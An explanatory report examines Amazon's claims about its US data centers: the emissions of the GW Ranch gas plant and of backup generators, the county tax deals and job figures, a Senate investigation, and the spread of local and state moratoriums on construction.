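Pacifico GW LLC, part of the developer Pacifico Energy, applied for the air permit, according to the *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* from TCEQ, the Texas environmental regulator. The state issued the permit in January 2026. Amazon's involvement became public only in August, after it filed to construct three data center buildings and the research firm Cleanview matched the filings to satellite images of cleared land. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Amazon then confirmed it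 had acquired the site and planned to buy the plant's power. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres* (2026) described Amazon as financially backing the plant. Pacifico is developing the plant, but its purpose is to serve Amazon, so Amazon shares responsibility for the emissions.

The permit for the West Texas gas plant allows it to emit 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, which some reports give as 30 million metric tons. This is a legal limit, and plants rarely reach theirs because turbines need repairs and operators keep some in reserve. *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant* (Webb, 2026) compares the limit with the actual emissions of the dirtiest US power plant in 2024, an Alabama coal plant that emitted more than 20 million tons of carbon dioxide.

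GW Ranch will probably stay well below its limit. Its 35 turbines could generate 7.65 gigawatts if they all ran at full power, but Thomas noted that the permit also describes a normal output of 5 gigawatts. Scaling the permitted emissions down in proportion gives a rough idea of the likely range:

| | Tons a year |
| --- | --- |
| Permit ceiling | 33 million |
| 5 gigawatts, day and night | About 22 million |
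| First phase of 1 gigawatt, day and night | About 4 million |

The first phase is due to start in the first half of 2027, according to Enerdata's *Pacifico Energy receives permit for a 7.7 GW gas and BESS project* (2026), so it is wrong to say that Amazon's plant "emits" 33 million tons a year. Even at the middle figure of 22 million tons, GW Ranch's emissions would rival those of the country's dirtiest coal plant and equal about a quarter of Amazon's 2025 carbon footprint.

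Amazon says it remains committed to net-zero carbon emissions by 2040 and is exploring solar power and batteries at the site. Pacifico has mentioned up to 750 megawatts of solar. In West Texas, that much capacity would generate an average of perhaps 210 megawatts over the year, about 4% of what a 5-gigawatt campus would use. Amazon also points to nearly 10 gigawatts of carbon-free projects it has supported in Texas, but those would have reduced emissions with or without the gas plant.

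Luke Metzger, who runs the advocacy group Environment Texas, told Webb that rules requiring data centers to bring their own power may push them toward gas and away from a Texas grid that is adding wind, solar and batteries. This seems to be happening in Texas, where a handful of data center projects would emit more than 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026). A state that protects ratepayers this way may keep bills lower but increase pollution. It could avoid this by also limiting emissions from the new power supply.

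Amazon's claim about GW Ranch and electricity bills mostly holds. A plant with no connection to the grid can't raise what other customers pay for power lines or capacity. It could affect the price of gas, but running 5 gigawatts would take around a billion cubic feet of gas a day, just under 1% of US production. The claim will be weaker if the campus switches to grid power, which Amazon says it is designed to do when a connection becomes available. Texans should ask who will pay for that connection, and whether the turbines will then shut down, stand by as backup or sell power.

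People nearby have more reason to worry about other pollutants. The application listed 2,830 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and 991 tons of fine particles, which lodge deep in the lungs. These figures are also ceilings, and they assume the turbines have pollution controls. Once the plant is running, residents can compare them with the annual emissions inventory that Texas requires from large sources. Carbon dioxide is easy to estimate from fuel records, since burning a million cubic feet of gas produces about 60 tons of it.

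### Backup generators

Diesel generators at an ordinary data center emit far less than a plant like GW Ranch, but they are often much closer to homes. Amazon says its generators run about ten hours a year.

At that rate, the yearly total is modest even for a big site. Virginia allowed 201 generators at Amazon's site in Spotsylvania County. If each produces 2.5 megawatts, running them all at full power for ten hours would release up to 35 tons of nitrogen oxides under Tier 2, the federal standard that most large emergency generators meet, but less than 4 tons under Tier 4. Tier 4 also cuts the limit on soot by 85%, so Amazon's promise to use Tier 4 generators is a real improvement.

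The improvement will be smaller during routine tests. Tier 4 generators usually remove nitrogen oxides with a catalyst that works only when hot, and a short test may end before the catalyst warms up. It helps most in a long outage, when the generators would otherwise emit the most pollution.

Amazon promised Tier 4 generators only at new sites, so people who live beside an older data center don't benefit. Amazon should say whether a new building on an existing campus counts as a new site. If it doesn't count, Amazon could double the size of a campus and keep buying dirtier generators for it.

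Ten hours is also a typical figure that doesn't bind Amazon. Federal rules let emergency generators run up to 100 hours a year for maintenance and testing, and set no limit during emergencies. If all 201 generators in the example ran through a three-day blackout, the older models could release about 250 tons of nitrogen oxides near the same few neighborhoods.

Efforts to hold down bills could add to those hours. A data center that agrees to use less grid power on the hottest afternoons can pause some of its computing or draw on batteries, but it can also start its diesel generators when smog is often at its worst. A county or state regulator can use the air permit to cap the hours, ban tests on days with poor air quality and forbid running the diesels to reduce demand on the grid. Each generator has a meter that counts its running hours, so a resident can request the logs and check whether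 ten hours is accurate.

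## What a county gains in jobs and taxes

Amazon's main response to concerns about higher bills, noise and exhaust is that its data centers bring tax money and jobs. In his October post, Garman put the tax revenue at more than $3 billion in St. Joseph County, Indiana, and at more than $1.8 billion over 25 years in Montgomery County, Missouri. He also said data centers save a homeowner in Loudoun County, Virginia, $5,800 a year, and cited job numbers for Madison County, Mississippi, and Newton County, Georgia. The tax claims are better supported than the job claims, but the Missouri figure is the top of a very wide range, and few counties could repeat Loudoun's result.

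### A worked example from Missouri

A county can calculate its net gain by starting with the tax Amazon would owe without any special deal, then subtracting property-tax abatements, the state's sales-tax exemption and any public spending the project adds.

Montgomery County is the best place to try this, because documents connected to a lawsuit by opponents revealed details of its deal. Gray's *Billion-dollar tax break for Amazon?* takes its main figures from a cost-benefit plan that the law firm Gilmore Bell prepared for the county. The plan has a low case, in which Amazon builds only the first phase, and a high case, in which it builds the whole campus.

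Amazon will pay full property tax on the land and buildings. The abatement covers servers and other equipment, which Missouri taxes separately as personal property. Under Chapter 100 of the state's laws, a county can take legal title to the equipment, which exempts it from tax, and lease it back to the company. The company then makes smaller "payments in lieu of taxes." Amazon would pay $3 million a year from 2028 to 2032, then 5% of the normal equipment tax for ten years and 25% for another ten, according to ABC 17 News' *Montgomery County Commission approves framework for Amazon tax incentives* (2025).

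| Over 25 years | First phase only | All 17 buildings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax on land and buildings | $327 million | $1,554 million |
| Normal tax on equipment | $319 million | $1,291 million |
| Minus the abatement | −$244 million | −$982 million |
| What Amazon would pay | $402 million | $1,863 million |
| Minus tax the land would have produced anyway | −$0.2 million | −$0.2 million |
| Minus the sales-tax exemption | Not public | Not public |
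| Minus added public costs | Not public | Not public |

Garman's $1.8 billion is therefore what local governments would collect if Amazon builds everything. If it stops after the first phase, they would collect less than a quarter of that. The Missouri Department of Economic Development's announcement of the project gave the county's estimate as "hundreds of millions of dollars", which is a safer number to plan around. The $1.8 billion is what remains after the abatement, so subtracting the $982 million from it would count the abatement twice.

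Money that arrives in 2052 is also worth less than money today. If the payments came evenly over the 25 years, the high case would be worth about $1.2 billion now at a 4% discount rate, and the low case about $250 million.

Nobody has published an estimate of the added public costs, but Amazon and its developer, NorthPoint, have agreed to cover some of the obvious ones. NorthPoint will pay for road improvements. According to Bruns's trade magazine article *Missouri*, Amazon says it will replace a railroad crossing with a bridge and donate its new water system to the local water district. The district will then have to maintain the system.

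In the low case, the project would have to add $16 million a year to local spending to cancel the gain, which is more than the county's entire annual budget of about $11 million. So local governments as a group will almost certainly gain more than they spend on the project, provided Amazon finishes the first phase.

The county also gave up some control over the project, which the table doesn't show. Its agreement with NorthPoint freezes the zoning, road and sound rules that apply to the project as of the day the county issues the first construction permit. If the campus is louder than expected, the county can't tighten the sound limit.

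### Why servers make an unreliable tax base

Computers lose taxable value fast. Missouri's schedule sets a server's value at 85% of its cost in the first year, about 60% in the second, and 42%, 25% and 10% in the next three. The tax applies to a third of that value.

If Amazon installs $100 million of servers and the combined local tax rate is 6%, the normal tax would be $1.7 million in the first year, $200,000 in the fifth, and about $4.4 million over all five years. Over the same period, the servers would bring in about $220,000 in the decade when Amazon pays 5% of the normal tax and $1.1 million in the decade when it pays 25%.

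The later payments thus depend on Amazon still buying new equipment into the 2040s. If it moves its newest chips to another state and leaves old ones in Missouri, the normal tax on them will be small, and Amazon will pay only 25% of it. The county should ask how often Gilmore Bell assumed Amazon would replace its servers.

Buildings hold their value longer, and they account for more than 80% of the projected revenue in both cases. That makes the county's deal sounder than it looks from the abatement alone. The remaining risk is that Amazon could challenge the assessor's valuation of its buildings, as large property owners often do. A county can reduce that risk by getting Amazon to agree in advance to a minimum value.

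### Who in the county gets the money

Schools would receive around 60% of Amazon's payments in Montgomery County. According to the Missouri Times, the local school district would receive an average of $9.3 million a year in the low case and $44.6 million in the high case. Its current budget is $16 million. The district could use the new money to lower its tax rate, which would help homeowners and farmers too. County residents in other school districts would gain much less.

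The county government would get only about 3.5% of the total, or $550,000 a year in the low case. If the project added $1 million a year to the cost of the sheriff, the road crews and the planning office, the county's own budget would be worse off, even though the schools would have much more money. One-time payments would help at first. Amazon promised $1.5 million in each of 2026 and 2027, and NorthPoint promised $3 million in 2026.

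Missouri lets ambulance and fire districts opt out of this kind of abatement, and the ones here did. In the low case, the ambulance district would get about $900,000 a year from Amazon's equipment and the schools about $650,000, even though the schools' tax rate is roughly eight times as high. These estimates come from comparing the projected totals with the real estate portion that The Missouri Times reported for 2029. Without the abatement, the schools would collect around $7 million a year from the same equipment.

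The county later got better terms from Google for a campus across the highway. ABC 17 News' *Montgomery County Commissioner defends Google data center amid pushback, concerns* (2026) put Google's tax savings at $1.62 billion to $2.19 billion. KBIA's *Montgomery County approves a tax incentive package for Google data center* (2026) put its payments in lieu of taxes at $1.05 billion to $1.42 billion. So Google would pay about 39% of the normal tax on its equipment, compared with 24% for Amazon. At Google's percentage, Amazon would owe roughly $200 million more over 25 years if it builds the full campus.

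JoAnn Reagan, a resident, told Gray, "We have a bad bargain. Amazon had a good bargain." She was right when the deal is compared with Google's terms, but the county still gets far more than the $8,000 a year in tax that the land produced before.

### St. Joseph County, Indiana

The $3 billion figure for St. Joseph County is harder to assess, because its meaning depends on how many years it covers and whether it is what remains after subtracting the tax abatements. Bill Schalliol, the county's director of economic development, said the incentives would save Amazon about $1.9 billion, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*. Hometown News Now reported that Amazon will pay half the normal tax on its real estate for ten years and will be exempt on 85% of its servers and equipment for 35 years.

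Garofalo (2025), a critic of such deals, counted a much larger total in *How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals*, up to $8 billion in "various incentives" for the project. Both totals could be right, since Schalliol was describing the county's package and Garofalo may have included state incentives.

The county council approved the deal 7 to 2 in August 2024. Amy Drake, who voted against it, objected that homeowners were unlikely to get a similar cut, Data Center Dynamics reported. County officials said the campus could take 20 to 30 years to finish, according to ABC57's *County Council advances tax abatements for Amazon Data Center*, so a resident who retires in 2035 may see only part of the $3 billion.

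### Whether other counties can expect what Loudoun got

The arithmetic behind the $5,800 figure for Loudoun is plausible. The county has around 150,000 households, and $5,800 from each would come to $870 million a year. Loudoun collects about $1.2 billion a year from data centers, so homeowners would replace nearly three-quarters of that money, and other businesses and landlords would pay the rest.

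But "save" assumes that Loudoun would have spent as much without the data centers. With $1.2 billion less, the county would probably have built fewer schools and parks and also charged higher taxes. Homeowners have received part of the benefit as services, and the $5,800 is better understood as the tax increase they would face if the data centers vanished and the county cut no spending.

The data center industry has paid for much of the research on Virginia's gains. In 2026 the consulting firm Mangum Economics produced a report on the state's data centers for the Northern Virginia Technology Council, a business group whose members include data center companies. The report's numbers may still be right, but such a group has little reason to ask what else the county might have done with the land.

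Amazon's own figures show how much the tax take varies between states. Amazon reports the following investment since 2011 and payments in 2024, and the last column divides one by the other:

| Place | Invested | Property taxes and fees, 2024 | Per $1,000 invested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | $91.5 billion | $542.9 million | $5.93 |
| Northern California | $5.7 billion | $20.6 million | $3.61 |
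| Eastern Oregon (includes other payments) | $39.2 billion | $54.2 million | $1.38 |
| Ohio | $19.7 billion | $9.2 million | $0.47 |

Some of the investment was in buildings that weren't yet on the tax rolls, so the last column is only a rough guide. Still, a dollar invested in Virginia yielded more than twelve times as much tax as a dollar invested in Ohio. Ohio doesn't tax business equipment, and local abatements reduce the tax on many buildings. Loudoun became rich by taxing the computers every year, at a little over $4 per $100 of assessed value, and a county that abates its equipment tax gives up this source of revenue.

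Loudoun County is an outlier even within Virginia. The best independent evidence on the state comes from the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's research staff. In December 2024, it found that the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five localities with established data centers.

Tax revenue from data centers can also be unsteady. In 2021, Loudoun's tax receipts from data center equipment were about $60 million below forecast. A large county with many data center owners can absorb a shortfall, but a rural county with one owner might have to lay off teachers.

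Morrow County, Oregon, is a closer comparison for most rural places. Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon's deal there exempted it from nearly three-quarters of the property taxes other businesses pay, yet its data centers still supplied a third of the county's property tax revenue. A company can get a very generous discount and still be the largest taxpayer. *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026) gives a statewide overview of the workforce and public finances, including payments beyond property tax. The Lemelson Foundation, a charity, paid for the study, but it relies partly on information from the industry and others that the researchers did not verify.

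A small county could gain more per household than Loudoun. Montgomery County has perhaps 4,600 households, so Amazon's projected payments come to about $3,500 per household a year in the low case and $16,000 in the high case. Unlike the revenue Loudoun has already received, most of Montgomery's is still a forecast.

### Counting the jobs

Building a data center takes far more people than running one. JLARC found that about 1,500 workers may be on site at the peak of construction. A typical 250,000-square-foot building then has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of whom work for contractors. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reported more than 1,500 construction workers and about 100 permanent positions at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

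Construction jobs are worth having, and a campus that takes ten years to build can support them for a long time. But AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* points out that many of the best-paid electricians travel from project to project. They take much of their pay home with them.

Announcements often list more permanent jobs than the documents behind them, so the enforceable number is the one to use in a budget. In St. Joseph County, Amazon announced at least 1,000 jobs, while development documents showed around 400, according to Indiana Public Radio's *Amazon company behind $11 billion St. Joseph County project, Gov. Holcomb announces*. In Montgomery County, the state announced 400 direct jobs, but Amazon has to create and keep only 150 to retain its abatement.

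Those 150 jobs must pay about $85,000 a year on average, 50% more than the county's average in 2025. National advertising implies much higher pay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Community and Economic Impacts of Data Centers* (2026) describes careers that pay more than twice the national average wage, or around $140,000. At $85,000, the 150 jobs add about $13 million a year in wages, some of which will go to people who live in other counties.

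The biggest job totals come from models. Amazon says its data center investment supports more than 37,000 full-time jobs a year across the United States, including jobs at its suppliers and "induced" jobs, such as those of a waiter whose customers work at a data center. Amazon's fact sheet on Missouri credits its economic impact figures there to a consultant, Keystone Strategy. Amazon describes the method as "Input-Output".

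An input-output model estimates how much business and employment a company's spending supports, using past data on purchases between industries. It normally assumes that the workers and materials would otherwise be idle. If an electrician leaves a hospital project to wire a data center, the model counts the job gained at the data center but not the loss at the hospital. It also leaves out the teachers or road workers a county might have hired with the tax it waived.

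These additions can be much larger than the original number. In a report for an industry group, PwC attributed 4.7 million American jobs to data centers. According to the Consumer Federation of America, only about 600,000 of those were direct, so PwC counted nearly seven modeled jobs for each direct one.

Garman's examples from Mississippi and Georgia should be sorted the same way. When Amazon announced its $10 billion project in Madison County, Mississippi, in 2024, it promised at least 1,000 jobs. A figure far above that probably includes construction workers or jobs estimated by an economic model. Residents of Newton County, Georgia, can ask how many of the site's permanent workers live in the county.

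Critics often divide the tax break by the number of jobs. For Montgomery County, the result is $1.6 million per job in the low case (150 jobs) and $2.5 million in the high case (400 jobs). Garofalo cites an average of $1.95 million from 11 earlier deals that the watchdog group Good Jobs First studied. The calculation is a good answer to anyone who defends an abatement as a jobs program, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to accept the project, since the main local benefit is the tax that Amazon still pays.

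A better objection is that the site could have held a business with more jobs. AI Now cites a report by Indiana Michigan Power in which data centers created a hundredth as many jobs as other industries for the same amount of power. If a factory also wants a county's only large substation, it would employ far more people than the data center, but the comparison matters little where no factory has shown interest in twenty years.

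### The Senate investigation

On 8 October 2026, six days after Garman's post, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal published the results of a year-long investigation into these claims. Popli (2026) reported it first in *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers*. The senators worked through their own offices rather than a committee, so they could not force companies to answer.

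The senators had begun their inquiry in December 2025 with letters about electricity costs to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and three data center companies, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix (Senator Warren's office, *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers' Role*, 2025). They later extended it to jobs, tax breaks and secrecy, and their staff interviewed company employees.

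Developers routinely cite construction jobs when they ask for incentives, but several companies refused to give full figures for permanent jobs. Those that answered reported about one permanent worker per megawatt. At that ratio, a site that uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes would employ about 100 people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*.

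Amazon's 2.2-gigawatt Indiana campus appears to provide even fewer jobs per megawatt. It would have one job for every 2.2 megawatts if it employs 1,000 people, and one for every 5.5 megawatts if it employs 400.

The investigators concluded that developers may gain most from sales-tax exemptions on computer equipment, rather than from property-tax breaks. They estimated that graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, make up about 39% of the cost of an average one-gigawatt AI data center, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua's summary of Popli's article.

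This helps fill one of the gaps in the Montgomery County table. If chips are 39% of Amazon's $10 billion investment there, they will cost $3.9 billion. Missouri exempts qualifying data centers from its 4.225% state sales tax, so the exemption could be worth about $165 million on the first set of chips, and replacements would add to that. Most of this loss falls on the state budget, so a project can be a good deal for Montgomery County but a much worse one for taxpayers in the rest of Missouri.

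Whether the state loses that money depends on where Amazon would have built otherwise. If Amazon chose Missouri because of the exemption, the state would not have collected the tax without it. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using Virginia's exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. The economist Timothy Bartik, reviewing research on business incentives in general, found that they change between 2% and 25% of location decisions. Data centers may well be more sensitive to incentives than most businesses because they can choose among many states, but they also need land and power that only some places have.

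The exemption gives a state less of an advantage now that so many others offer one. Hong (2026), in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*, counted 36 states with tax incentives for data centers. Each state has a reason to keep its incentive while the others do, but together they give up revenue on projects that would mostly have been built somewhere in the country anyway. The cost is also hard to predict. Garofalo reported that Texas expected to forgo $130 million in 2025 but actually gave up $1 billion. Carleton (2026), in *A Lucrative Tax Break Is Fueling Pennsylvania's Amazon Data Center Boom*, reported that Pennsylvania legislators from both parties want to repeal the tax break that Amazon's projects use.

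Companies will keep asking for such tax breaks, Warren said in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Amazon has not matched Microsoft's promise to stop seeking local property-tax reductions. In Montgomery County, that promise would have been worth between $244 million and $982 million. The higher figure is nearly equal to Built Together's national budget.

The senators also asked about new power plants and lines that would not be needed without a company's data center. None of the seven companies agreed that it should pay the full cost. They said they would pay the direct cost of serving their sites but argued that other customers might also benefit from the new equipment. That can be true of a particular power line. When Amazon says it covers the improvements its data centers require, a county should therefore ask who decides which improvements those are.

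## Whether blocked projects threaten the US lead in AI

A county that has weighed the taxes against the bills and the noise may still hear that it owes something to the country. Garman opened his October post with this argument, before he made any promises. It has four steps:

1. The countries that lead in AI will shape it and gain the most from it, in wealth and in military power, and a country that falls behind may never catch up.
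2. To stay ahead, the United States has to build data centers quickly.
3. States and localities are considering more than 100 moratoriums.
4. If those moratoriums pass, the country could lose the race, with consequences that last for generations.

The last step in the argument is the weakest, because companies were still building at a record pace in October even though local governments had already passed several hundred moratoriums. Pauses ordered by state governments are a more serious obstacle, especially the one in Texas.

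### What it would mean to lead

Large data centers matter for the most capable AI. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) names Amazon's Indiana campus among the sites behind GPT-6 and other leading models. Garman expects AI to run defense systems, intelligence analysis and cyber defense, and a country probably could not do much of that without a lot of computers.

It is less certain that the gains would last. They might last if strong AI helps its owners build the next generation faster, because a small lead could then grow. But useful technologies also spread, and countries gained from electricity by using it widely, whether or not their engineers had invented it.

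Garman also doesn't define the lead. It could mean having the best models, the most profitable companies or the most computers in the US. A data center that Amazon builds in Spain helps make a US company more profitable without increasing the computing power located in the US. Much of what AWS runs is ordinary business software, so a given rezoning may have little to do with the US lead in AI, and a county can ask what the building is for.

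Garman adds that private industry is paying for all this "without taxpayer money", unlike the highways. Private industry does pay for the construction, but dozens of states waive sales tax on the equipment.

### Where the $68 billion came from

Uko (2026) attached a dollar figure to Garman's argument in the Tom's Hardware headline *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead*. When warning about the AI race, Garman cited the number of moratoriums but gave no dollar amount.

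The figure comes from Data Center Watch, which Techstrong IT describes as a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. It covers 45 projects that local opposition blocked or delayed from April through June 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Bloomberg reported the figure on 21 September, eleven days before Garman's post, so the headline probably combines two separate stories.

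Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives a much larger count for the previous quarter, at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. For all of 2025, Fortune (2026) reported at least 48 projects worth $156 billion.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
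| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

The $68 billion is about half the previous quarter's total, so it is a poor sign of a growing threat. Opposition did grow that spring, since local governments passed far more moratoriums than before. But many of them acted before any developer had arrived, so there was no project to count. The two quarters of 2026 total $198 billion, though a project stuck in both could be counted twice.

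Data Center Watch's earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered a period that ended in March 2025 and counted projects held up by opposition of any kind. In August 2026, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, attributed the $64 billion to bans and restrictions by more than 100 local governments. *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, attributed it to 54 moratoriums. Most of the moratoriums now in force didn't exist when Data Center Watch made its count.

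### What "blocked or delayed" covers

A blocked project has lost an approval it needs or been withdrawn by its developer, while a delayed project may still open. In the $64 billion count, only $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion was delayed. The public summary for early 2026 gives one figure for both categories combined. Headlines often leave out "delayed". For example, Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* described all of the projects as "successfully blocked".

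Even a refusal may not be final. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but Fortune reported that construction began weeks later. Developers elsewhere have gone to court over blocked projects and started to win, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

The dollar values are what developers announced, usually for a whole campus that would take years to finish. They are also a poor guide to computing capacity, because some announcements seem to include far more of the equipment than others. Amazon's $11 billion campus in Indiana is designed for 2.2 gigawatts, or $5 billion per gigawatt. According to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*, Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, should reach 5 gigawatts for more than $50 billion, or more than $10 billion per gigawatt. $68 billion would buy about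 14 gigawatts at Amazon's price but less than 7 at Meta's.

Many announced projects would never have opened, even without local opposition. Developers had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts to the Texas grid by June, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 311 of those gigawatts never to be built, as 李佳 (2026) reported in a Chinese-language article, *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判*. Worldwide, TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) compared more than 200 gigawatts of announcements with a forecast of just over 100 gigawatts built in five years. When a town blocks a speculative project that would never have opened, the country loses no computing capacity, but the project's full announced price can still be included in the total for blocked projects.

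Some blocked projects also move. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Truth on the Market, 2026) makes an economic case against moratoriums. It argues that demand persists after a ban, so the facility "simply goes elsewhere" and takes its tax revenue with it. This is a fair warning to a county that rejects a data center, but it also weakens Garman's argument, because the United States still has the data center if it moves two counties over. The national loss is the delay, unless the project leaves the country or nobody builds it.

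### How many moratoriums there are

Garman was counting proposals. The number that governments have already passed is much higher, though nobody agrees on it:

- Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported in June that localities had enacted more than 300 temporary or permanent bans since 2023, the vast majority of them in 2026.
- Interconnected, a technology newsletter, had 55 active moratoriums on its dashboard in April and 183 in August.
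- ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counted towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or a ban in early October.
- Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, gave "more than 300" local moratoriums at the end of October.

Some of the gap comes from what each source includes. For example, a tally of every pause passed since 2023 includes those that have expired. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a dataset last updated in April, lists 222 measures, but they cover solar, wind, battery and cryptocurrency projects as well as data centers. Of the 222 measures, 148 were in force, 24 were pending, and 50 had expired, been replaced or been withdrawn.

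The number of data center moratoriums rose very fast. Davis and Olson charted 173 new ones in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In a single week of September, eight more jurisdictions approved moratoriums, according to *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026).

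The measures vary a lot in length. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes several that officials passed without a local project in front of them:

| Place | Length | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harpersville, Alabama | Six months | Developers had approached neighboring towns |
| Superior, Wisconsin | One year | Google had proposed a data center across the state line |
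| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months | The county wanted time to write land-use and environmental rules |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Until 2031 | Officials were worried about the water supply |

A few places have gone further and banned data centers permanently. Woodford County was the first in Kentucky to do so, and 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban. The city council of Jefferson, Texas, only passed a resolution opposing data centers, without imposing a moratorium.

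Most of these are pauses to give officials time to write rules, an approach the law firm WilmerHale describes in *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data and make projects more transparent.

### New York's one-year pause

New York was the first state to impose a pause of its own. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that temporarily stops certain state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that serve big cloud and AI companies.

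The order pauses certain permits for large data centers. A developer that already has the permits it needs can continue, and smaller data centers can still apply. A large project that lacks one of the affected permits has to wait, even if its town wants it. The one-year pause would end in mid-July 2027 unless the state extends it. By late September the state had published new guidelines for data center development, so officials are using at least some of the time to write rules.

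SemiAnalysis estimates that the order has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt, Davis and Olson reported. That is a lot for one state and more than the typical local moratorium delays, but it is less than half of what Amazon alone is building in northern Indiana.

Other states hesitated to copy New York at first, though lawmakers had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states by August, McGuireWoods reported. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium in March. Like the House bill on NDAs, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

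### Why local moratoriums have stopped so little

SemiAnalysis compared local moratoriums with individual projects and estimated in September that about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with local restrictions, but that only 1.5 gigawatts faced a delay. Tom's Hardware reported in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* that by mid-October the estimate of delayed capacity had risen to about 2.3 gigawatts across three projects, out of 21 gigawatts. The delayed capacity is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027.

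If a county stops approving rezonings for 12 months, only projects that need a rezoning from that county during those months have to wait. Construction can continue on a campus that already has its rezoning, or on one inside a city that makes its own zoning decisions. A developer that won't need a rezoning for another 18 months isn't delayed either, because the pause will be over by then.

SemiAnalysis sells data about the construction boom, mostly to investors and suppliers, and some people doubt its forecasts. Ontiveros and colleagues mention the investor Brad Gerstner, who thought that only about 25 gigawatts would get built in 2027. They respond with images of 40 campuses due that year and already well advanced, totaling more than 24 gigawatts. Industrial Info Resources, another research company, reports the same trend in *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*. I would not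 rely on the exact forecast, but images of steel frames with cooling equipment installed are strong evidence that the construction is real.

### Texas, and the position in December

State pauses are harder to avoid than local ones, and there have been more of them since August. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, a SemiAnalysis article published two days before the midterm elections, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) still considered the capacity due in 2027 safe, because about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the top 20 states was already under construction. They were much less sure of 2028, when they expected the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts, most of it not yet started.

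These are the main state measures in early December:

| State | What has stopped | Since | Until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Certain environmental permits for new hyperscale sites | 14 July | July 2027 |
| Texas | New connections to the grid, during the audit | 3 August | No fixed date |
| Texas | Permits from the state environmental regulator | 21 September | No fixed date |
| Oregon | Air and water-discharge permits, after an earlier freeze on state land | 9 October | 1 July 2027 |

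Texas matters most because SemiAnalysis expects it to add about 18 gigawatts in 2028, close to 30% of the new capacity it expects nationwide. Before the September freeze, a developer that couldn't connect to the grid could plan its own gas plant instead. The freeze also removed that option, because a gas plant needs an air permit. Amazon's GW Ranch project got its air permit in January, before the freeze.

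The grid operator, ERCOT, aims to file its audit report by 10 December. Permitting can resume only after a separate review of water use also finishes and Governor Abbott decides to reopen it. Each project then needs its own approval. If permitting resumes around the end of the year, many projects can absorb the delay. If it stays frozen until the legislature's regular session ends on 31 May, the freeze will have lasted about eight months, or close to a year if it continues until new laws take effect in late summer.

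The elections could add other states to the table. Barkin and colleagues looked at 20 nominees for governor in states with large amounts of data center capacity planned for 2028. Nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted conditions, with little difference between the parties. Depending on who won, states whose governors favored a pause would have between 5.7 and 30 gigawatts of that planned capacity. Most new governors take office in January, so any effect on permits will show up in 2027.

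The analysts worry far less about conditions than about pauses. A developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change a cooling design and then continue the project. Amazon has already offered several things these candidates ask for, including an end to NDAs.

### What else slows construction

Local opposition is one of several causes of delay for data centers, and most of the others probably cause longer delays. The biggest is getting power. John Ketchum, who runs the utility company NextEra Energy, said that connecting a large customer to the grid takes five to seven years in some areas, according to S&P Global. A six-month moratorium would not add to the delay at a site that already has to wait five years for electricity.

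Equipment and labor are also scarce. Introl puts the wait for large transformers at 128 to 144 weeks, or about two and a half years, and the construction industry's labor shortage at 439,000 workers. Introl sells data center services, so these figures deserve some caution. Companies that want to generate their own power must wait for gas turbines. GE Vernova, one of the few makers of large ones, expected its order book at the end of 2025 to stretch into 2029.

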